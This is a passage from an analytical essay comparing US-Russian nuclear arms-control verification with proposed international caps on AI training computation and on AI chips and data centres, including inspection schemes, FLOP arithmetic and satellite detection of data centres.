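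The declaration is what made such a small sample useful. Counting the warheads on one missile reveals almost nothing about a national total of 1,550. But the host had committed itself to a number for that particular missile, and any mismatch would be evidence of a false declaration. If a fraction *f* of the missiles carried more than their declared load, and inspectors picked *m* missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

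$$P = 1-(1-f)^m$$

If 5 per cent of missiles were overloaded and inspectors picked ten missiles a year, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in one year and a 92 per cent chance over five. These odds are slightly too high, because some of the ten yearly inspections could go to bomber bases, where there were no missiles to open. In a force of 400 missiles, putting two extra warheads on each overloaded missile would add only 40 warheads, less than 3 per cent of the limit.

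An inspection could not show what was on the other missiles, or what crews would load after the inspectors left. It did not confirm that each bump was a nuclear warhead, though a government had little reason to use up its allowance on decoys. According to Morić and Korda, the hour's delay was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers off the base, and American inspectors saw this happen.

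The covers protected a missile's secrets but caused trouble by hiding some of what inspectors had come to see. Russian inspectors disliked the hard covers on the American Trident II submarine missile because they suspected that the missile could carry more than eight warheads. The Americans had raised a similar problem with the SS-25 under START I. In an understanding published by the Department of Defense, the Americans expected Russia to allow additional measurements of the cover and to use seals, so that inspectors could confirm the cover was in its proper position.

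Bombers still had a counting rule. Each counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more, because bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons and counting the weapons on board would usually have given zero.

### Access and politics changed together

| Treaty | Launchers and bombers | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 2,250 | No overall limit on spares | No limit on the total |
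| INF | Launchers banned within the range limits | Banned within the range limits | No limit |
| START I | 1,600 deployed | 250 spares for mobile launchers; ceiling on throw-weight | 6,000 attributed |
| New START | 700 deployed, 800 in all | Spares monitored but not limited | 1,550 declared |

The sequence broadly fits the idea that what treaties cap depends on what the parties can observe. Treaties limited missiles and warheads as inspectors gained access, and the warhead count was most exact once inspectors could look under the nose cone.

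The agreement to limit missiles and warheads once inspectors were admitted does not show that access was the cause. Reagan proposed limits on warheads and throw-weight in May 1982, when no Soviet leader was offering to admit inspectors, so Washington did not wait for access before asking for these caps. Soviet missiles had nearly three times the throw-weight of American ones and would have taken most of the cuts, so Moscow had a reason to refuse even if inspectors were admitted. Gorbachev changed the Soviet position on inspection and on reductions within a few years of each other, so we cannot separate the effects of the two changes, and the same problem affects Coe and Vaynman's comparison of 1964 and 1972.

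Two later treaties are harder to reconcile with the view that arms agreements limited what each side could observe. In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,700 to 2,200 and had no inspections of its own. START I was still in force and supplied some information, but it attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber, so its totals could not confirm how many were actually deployed. Relations were good enough that neither government insisted on more verification.

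New START later dropped some limits that inspectors had helped to check. It had no ceiling on throw-weight, although the two sides still exchanged telemetry from up to five launches a year. It also ended permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, monitored spare missiles without limiting their number. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes its verification system as less costly and complex than START I's. Inspectors' access probably made more kinds of limit possible, and the two governments kept those they still cared about. If access alone had determined what they capped, the dropped limits should have survived.

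All these agreements except the Moscow Treaty limited launchers. A missile without a launcher is of little use in the first hours of a war, and a new silo or submarine is still slow to build and easy to see. New START even counted empty launchers, to stop either side from filling them quickly. None of the agreements limited warheads in storage. Although access to missiles had widened a great deal since 1979, New START's inspectors still could not enter either country's storage sites to count the warheads there.

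### The limits outlast the inspections

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, but the treaty's limits remained in force. In August 2022, when inspections might have resumed, Russia closed its sites to them. According to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Russia said that Western sanctions made it impossible for its inspectors to travel to the United States, which gave the Americans a one-sided advantage. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, including data exchanges, but said Russia would keep to the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

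The loss mattered more for warheads than for missiles and bombers. In its last full declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700, so the Americans could have missed quite a few more and Russia would still have been within the limit. But it reported 1,549 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550, so two more would have put it over.

In January 2025 the State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the department was still highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. This was tolerable by the standard of adequate verification, and the department had called an earlier possible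 excess not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that NTM, not inspectors, produced the estimate that Russia might have exceeded the limit. So the United States could learn something about warheads from satellites and other intelligence, but not enough to settle a difference of a few dozen. Because the caps dated from 2010, these years are better evidence about what each side could verify than about what governments choose to cap.

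### After 5 February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on American or Russian strategic forces for the first time since 1972. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year. The Russian International Affairs Council described this as an arrangement with no inspections or data exchange, as in the previous three years, but also no build-up. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. The day before the treaty expired, Russia said it was no longer bound.

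Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026). His spokeswoman knew of no agreement to keep the old limits in the meantime. The United States wanted the new treaty to include China, which refused because its arsenal was much smaller. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

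Each side can still use NTM to count silos, submarines in port, bombers at their bases and many of the mobile launchers in garrison. Morić and Korda think large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to conceal. But the fastest ways to expand do not require new silos. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates of what each side could add:

| | Possible extra warheads | What it would take |
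|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs | up to 400 | Refitting missiles in their silos, and possibly refilling some empty silos |
| American submarines | 400–500, realistically | Many months of port visits |
| American bombers | up to 800 | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |
| Russian ICBMs | about 400 | Adding warheads to existing missiles |
| Russian submarines | 200–300 | Adding warheads to existing missiles |

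The United States deploys 400 ICBMs with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. Putting three warheads on each of those would double the number of warheads in the ICBM force, but a satellite count of silos in use would still be 400. Intelligence agencies might notice convoys and unusual work at the bases, but they could not easily establish the new total.

The two countries could return to counting by type, but the count would be crude. The United States still sometimes tests Minuteman III with several unarmed re-entry vehicles, as The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports. If every missile counted as three warheads on that basis, the 400 missiles would count as 1,200 warheads while carrying only 400. The parties would have to accept a much higher ceiling or give up missiles that the old one allowed.

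NTM have also lost some legal protection. A government that hides new launchers from satellites no longer breaches New START. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* lists the promise not to interfere with NTM among the things that gave each side confidence in the other. When New START's critics complained of weak monitoring, Krepon (2010) warned them in *National Blindness & National Technical Means* that killing such treaties also removes the inspections and the clauses that protect satellites.

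Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means" to recover some of the lost information without inspectors. A host would open chosen silos as a satellite passed, mark its mobile launchers so that they could be counted from space, and uncover the front ends of selected missiles. The other side would choose the missiles and the time, leaving the host little opportunity to remove warheads. Pictures taken from a few hundred kilometres up would reveal less about a warhead's design than an inspector might learn beside it. Analysts could not use them to tell a real warhead from a decoy, but could put an upper bound on how many warheads a missile carried. Like the MX shelters with openings in their roofs, the scheme works only if the country being watched cooperates.

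## Proposals to cap the FLOP used in AI training

Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries or how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. Even so, several published proposals for international agreements would cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train any one model. They depend on inspectors, records and monitoring devices to check compliance.

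### What a FLOP cap limits

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its outputs. A FLOP cap limits the total arithmetic used in training, regardless of how many chips are used or how long they run.

More computation has generally produced more capable models. The computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty centred on FLOP caps. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time someone tests a dangerous model it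 already exists. They propose capping computation instead because a developer can estimate it in advance.

One way to estimate it starts from the hardware:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}$$

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilization, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

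$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 29 days.

Another estimate starts from the model. As a standard approximation for language models, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. An invented model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

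An inspector with access to both sets of figures could compare the two estimates and ask about any large gap.

The 10,000 chips could instead spend those 29 days on a hundred training runs of 10²³ FLOP each, or on answering users' questions. The building and its cooling equipment would look the same. An outside observer who knew the number of chips could calculate the maximum amount of computation they could have done, but couldn't tell what they were used for or whether the purpose was harmful. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

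Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, capping the size of an event rather than the number of objects. But seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, and analysts can estimate its yield from the readings, whereas a training run sends out no comparable signal.

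### Thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four specify FLOP limits, and the other four focus on verification and do not specify a limit. The last column below uses the earlier example of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilization.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
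|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 2.9 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years |

The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below what developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

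The draft agreement also sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall the released copies, but it could restrict large modifications to them.

A cap on training FLOP needs a rule about what counts as one operation. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many eight-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get a larger allowance by switching to less precise arithmetic.

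Domestic laws use FLOP thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report on models trained above a threshold, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

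The EU and the United States both relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, and Ansari notes that neither had an independent technical way to check them. A domestic regulator can partly manage without one, because it can demand records and punish a company for lying. Those powers may not help under an international cap, because the government that holds them may be helping the company cheat.

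### Accounting for the chips' time

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computation was what its owner said it was and checking that nobody did any large undeclared computation. Undeclared work could happen in a hidden data centre or on chips that inspectors already know about. For known chips, inspectors could calculate how much computation the hardware could have done and subtract the jobs they had verified. If too little remained for a forbidden training run, the owner would pass this check.

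The share of computation that inspectors cannot verify has to be small. In 29 days the 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors verify 95 per cent of that, 5 × 10²³ FLOP remain unverified, which is half of Scher and colleagues' limit. After another month the unverified total reaches the limit. At the same rate of verification, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have enough unverified computation for five forbidden runs in the first month.

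Inspectors also have to know how efficiently the chips ran. If an owner reports 30 per cent utilization when the true figure is 40 per cent, a quarter of the computation goes unreported. Baker and colleagues list estimating the highest utilization a given job can achieve, and the power draw at that level, among the problems that still need research.

### Saved records and partial re-running

Shavit proposed a way to check declared training without watching every chip:

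1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if any of those numbers changed.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
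4. For each hash, the owner produces the transcript of the run that created those weights. The two sides then test the transcript, for instance by repeating parts of the training.

The scheme works if an owner cannot invent a smaller, innocent-looking training run that ends in exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks inventing one would be very difficult, because a single chip's share of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, but he leaves finding a proven and efficient test as an open problem. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, and even an honest repeat might not produce exactly the same weights.

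Random selection keeps the number of inspections down, as it did for missiles under New START. Suppose a share *q* of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those chips has a chance *r* of holding a record of it. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one record, inspectors need to check

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-qr)}$$

chips. In one of Shavit's cases, an owner has 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, which takes only 314 of them at full speed. With records saved about every ten days and a monthly round of inspections, *r* is about 95 per cent. Inspectors then need 771 checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

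For the whole world, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That required about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A tenfold lower limit needs about ten times as many checks, so at 10²⁴ FLOP the same world would need some 2,300 inspectors. (Strictly, the guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit, because records from the first half would look legal.)

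Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme until someone found a way. Many older chips also lack the security features the scheme needs.

The training records would be extremely sensitive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, in some futures, a state's AI code and weights could be comparable in secrecy to the location of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat the training on computers that both governments trusted not to leak. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters under joint physical guard, which could take in a great deal of data but release only the result of the check. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

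### Sensors, cables and people

Without seeing any code, inspectors could use power meters to measure how hard chips are working and network equipment to measure how much data passes between them. Ansari reports that software using such measurements identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the owners in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against deliberate disguise. Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily fake many simple measurements if it accepted some loss of speed.

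They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. When a model is trained across many chips, groups of chips usually have to exchange corrections to its weights repeatedly. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. An agreement could therefore allow fast connections within a pod of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to everything else. The pods could still answer questions in text but could not efficiently train a large model together.

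Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to see that nobody changed them. This resembles SALT II's exemption for aircraft that visibly could not perform a bomber's mission. A pod of 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilization would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. A low cap would therefore need smaller pods or some other check on what each pod was doing.

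Slow connections may also stop being much of an obstacle. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. By the approximation above, training a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the lowest threshold for a ban in the table.

Baker and colleagues also want devices that intercept the data passing between chips and security features inside the chips themselves. They would combine these with whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, so that a cheat who defeated one method could still be caught by another. The report by Harack and colleagues (2025), one of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, also combines inspectors and cameras with monitoring on and beside the chips. It includes cryptographic proof of training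 but not the re-running of declared jobs.

### What was ready in 2026

Most of the methods that could measure a FLOP total were still at the research stage in 2026. In April of that year, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty would most need were the least mature. The table draws on those ratings and on Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems.

| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
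|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Which chips are there and how they are connected | Ready |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Ready, but omits privately run data centres |
| Power metering | Roughly how much computation is happening | Ready for coarse estimates |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Could start quickly; effectiveness unclear |
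| Classifying jobs from measurements | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable with cooperative owners |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Research |
| Devices that tap the network | Whether chips ran only the declared job | Research |
| Tamper-resistant FLOP meters on chips | Total operations on each chip | Research |

The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations. But its designers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software, so a hostile government could not treat their readings as evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

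Nvidia's chips can also run a program in a sealed mode that hides the program's data and produces a signed statement of what ran. According to Ansari, existing versions of this mode did not work across many chips at once, while the largest training runs use thousands.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that people would still be able to circumvent the devices on and beside chips until research made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic despite this, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are probably right about a government that admits inspectors permanently and lets them see a lot. Physical access would help much less with a government that resisted inspection as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, since almost everything in the table requires the owner's cooperation.

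### The case for a cap on FLOP

A FLOP cap restricts the training that its supporters fear and leaves most other uses of the same chips alone. Hospitals could still run diagnostic software, and companies could keep serving existing chatbots. Scher and colleagues' draft would also let its technical body exempt areas such as self-driving cars and medicine.

A limit on hardware alone would have to be very strict to have the same effect as a cap on training FLOP. At 40 per cent utilization, about 800 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and about 80 can reach 10²⁴. To prevent a 10²⁵ FLOP run without checking how chips are used, an agreement would have to keep every cluster below 800 H100s and stop owners from joining clusters together. Governments that want both the economic benefits of AI and a limit on new models therefore have a strong reason to pay for verifying how chips are used.

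Arms control gives some reason to think a cap on training FLOP could be verified. Washington and Moscow exchanged telemetry tapes under START I after years of argument over encryption. Training records are private now, but two governments could agree to open them under controlled conditions, and each could then check the total FLOP against the treaty's limit.

The check also does not need to be exact. Shavit argues that failing to detect a training run of less than twice the limit might do little harm, because a model's error falls slowly as computation grows. This applies the standard of adequate verification to the size of a training run instead of the number of missiles.

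Verification of this kind could also serve other rules, as Baker and colleagues stress. Once inspectors can establish which model a developer trained, and with what data and code, they can check whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities or used a forbidden method. A government could therefore invest in the equipment without being sure that FLOP will remain the right thing to limit.

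### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

FLOP measures effort, and developers keep getting more from the same effort. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If *C*₀ is the computation needed now, then after *t* years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, using eight-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilization. The rate is an average of past progress and could easily change. The same fall would take 6.6 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of two each year, and 2.9 years if it fell by a factor of five.

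Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. Parties to an agreement with a fixed FLOP cap might have little warning of the next jump.

By 2025 this had affected some published thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they describe both models as near the frontier. Neither reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training and Miotti and Aguirre would start to require licences.

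A treaty body could lower the cap every year, but compliance would become harder to check. In Shavit's scheme, a cap that falls threefold each year needs about three times as many inspections each year. The number of inspectors would have to grow from 232 to nearly 19,000 after four years, even if no more chips were made.

Koopmanschap and Barten disagree that monitored data centres are the weak point, and expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first. If equipment watches every chip continuously, lowering the threshold does not by itself make any one chip harder to watch, although controlling more facilities costs more. Their argument is sound if continuous monitoring works, but such monitoring still needs several years of research.

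Scher and colleagues would slow the decline by restricting research on more efficient training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people are doing. This would change the kind of agreement involved, because inspectors would have to ask scientists what they were working on as well as add up operations. Satellites would reveal even less about this research than about training runs.

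Baker and colleagues think that no agreement is likely to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, but that verification could make it possible to oversee the most advanced models for long enough to let others prepare defences. If they are right, a cap that stops being effective after four years may still be worth having.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the point of use

Models now gain much of their ability after their initial training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 this way, starting from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues put R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, which suggests that the extra training took perhaps a third as much computation as the original. Both figures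 are rounded, so the true share could be much smaller. To address such training, they propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

Reinforcement learning also makes checking harder. Much of the computation goes to generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering users and needs little communication between distant chips. A limit on cables would therefore be a less reliable way to separate training from ordinary use. Inspectors would need to know whether the answers were going to customers or being used to train the model.

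A developer can also improve results without changing the weights, by having the model do more computation on each question. OpenAI's o-series of models, which began in 2024, made this a standard technique. None of that computation counts as training. A standard approximation is that a model uses two operations per weight for each token it generates, so the invented model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If the model first generates 100,000 tokens of working, the computation rises about a hundredfold, but the training total, to which the cap applies, stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

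Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the size of the initial training run was unlikely to remain a sufficient guide to danger, and that international limits might have to cover later training and use as well. A year later, Scher and colleagues proposed leaving use mostly unrestricted, reasoning that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. That judgement is much less safe for the models companies were using in late 2026. Scher and colleagues also warned that the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement, the harder monitoring would become, and that it might become impossible.

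An agreement could also limit the computation used to run models, but inspectors would then have to examine what people ask models to do, including confidential work by companies and armed forces. Ordinary users would lose most of the privacy that a cap on training FLOP offers them.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, if inspectors cannot establish for any reason that chips are doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. For those chips, the agreement would then limit how many may run instead of limiting FLOP per model.

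## Proposals to cap AI chips and data centres

A cap on hardware would limit chips regardless of what their owners compute with them. The argument from SALT is that governments can find large data centres from outside, as the United States and the Soviet Union could find each other's missile silos, so they should cap the data centres or their chips rather than the FLOP used in each training run.

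Some reasons for a hardware cap do not depend on SALT. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that advanced AI needs a great deal of computing hardware, and that hardware is easier to find, measure and withhold than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list limits on computing hardware, intrusive inspections and limits on observable features, such as a weapon's size, as ways to verify restrictions on military AI. Because reinforcement learning and long computations for individual users also need chips, a hardware cap covers them, while a cap on training FLOP can miss them.

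### What the proposals would count

The closest equivalent of SALT's ceilings would be a maximum number of chips for each country. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare includes one. Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues both propose the nearest alternative, a cap on production. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not enough for a country to build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

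*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting who can buy chips instead of how many exist. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", which borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. The scheme would start with a registry of uniquely numbered chips and later add random audits.

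Other proposals limit FLOP/s, the rate of computing. The table converts their limits into H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Scher and colleagues | No ban based on speed | 16 H100s |

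The bans set limits far below the computing power companies already have. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, the site with the most computing power in late 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. If the limits applied to whole sites, the owner of Colossus 2 would have to remove about 91 per cent of that capacity to meet Aguirre's limit and 99 per cent to meet Miotti's.

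A limit on computing speed helps enforce a limit on total computation by making violations slow. At 40 per cent utilization, a site at Miotti's speed limit would need almost eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which both proposals ban training, so inspectors would have a long time to notice a violation. A site at Aguirre's speed limit would need about 290 days.

### A register of chips

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft covers hardware in the most detail. It applies to any cluster of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in one building. The memory test makes it harder to train a large model across many small clusters.

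The draft would deal with these clusters as follows:

1. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country moves its clusters into facilities that it has declared. It also hands over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and updates it at least every 90 days.
2. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
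3. Broken and surplus chips stay in the count until inspectors certify their destruction, much as a launcher under SALT II counted until its owner dismantled it.
4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. A factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

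The figure of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at 50 per cent utilization with eight-bit arithmetic, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run. Scher and colleagues say eight might eventually be necessary, but they expect it to be hard even to find every cluster of more than 16.

The draft limits how many chips a country may keep together without inspectors, not how many it may own. A country could have a million chips in declared facilities, as long as inspectors could verify how they were used. Like SALT, the draft limits physical objects, but it relies on inspectors to check them, while SALT's ceilings worked without inspectors.

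One objection to the draft is that it leaves too many chips in the world. At 40 per cent utilization, Colossus 2 could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 minutes and 10²⁷ in 26 days. If a government expelled the inspectors and seized a site like that, other countries would have little time to respond. By contrast, American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar about four years before they expected it to start operating.

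Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more. They would keep both because existing AI is useful, and because chips gathered in known places are easier for other countries to watch and, if necessary, disable. Keeping them makes the agreement depend heavily on willingness to enforce it quickly.

### Data centres in satellite images

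A large data centre is hard to hide. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better usually show a very large hall with a flat or gently sloping roof, rows of backup generators, a substation, and often cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses cooling equipment, generators and substations to recognise AI data centres. Repeated images also show how construction is progressing. The Federation's two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and what was happening on the ground.

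But that study focuses on sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). Smaller sites may occupy ordinary buildings in a city. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs diminish as sites get smaller.

| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Does it stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes, on a building of only 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Barely; hospitals and supermarkets have them too |
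| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | No; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Cooling towers are informative because small buildings rarely have them. In the United States they serve 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones.

The main test of this reasoning used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They don't say how many larger sites it was tested on, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. Such mistakes would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

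Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are invisible. A program that could find 40 per cent of them would still miss four in a row about 13 per cent of the time. The largest site missed used 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cut-off could be well below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one public experiment. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis.

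Finding sites one by one has also left most chips unlocated. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue covered facilities holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 15 per cent. This is a minimum, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. By late 2026 the catalogue had grown to 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing, but Epoch does not say what share of the world's chips they hold. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

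All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 H100s, or even one with 100,000, though the larger site would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records would help only if the power company cooperated, and the owner could avoid them by generating power on site. A steady load of 10 MW is also not unusual. Estimates of the number of data centres above that size range from 335 to 1,325, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency-mining sites, some of which are much larger than 10 MW. American analysts learned a lot about Soviet missile tests from intercepted signals, but interception would reveal less about AI training because the chips exchange their data inside the building. Seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of cooling machinery underground, but only if someone already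 knew roughly where to put them.

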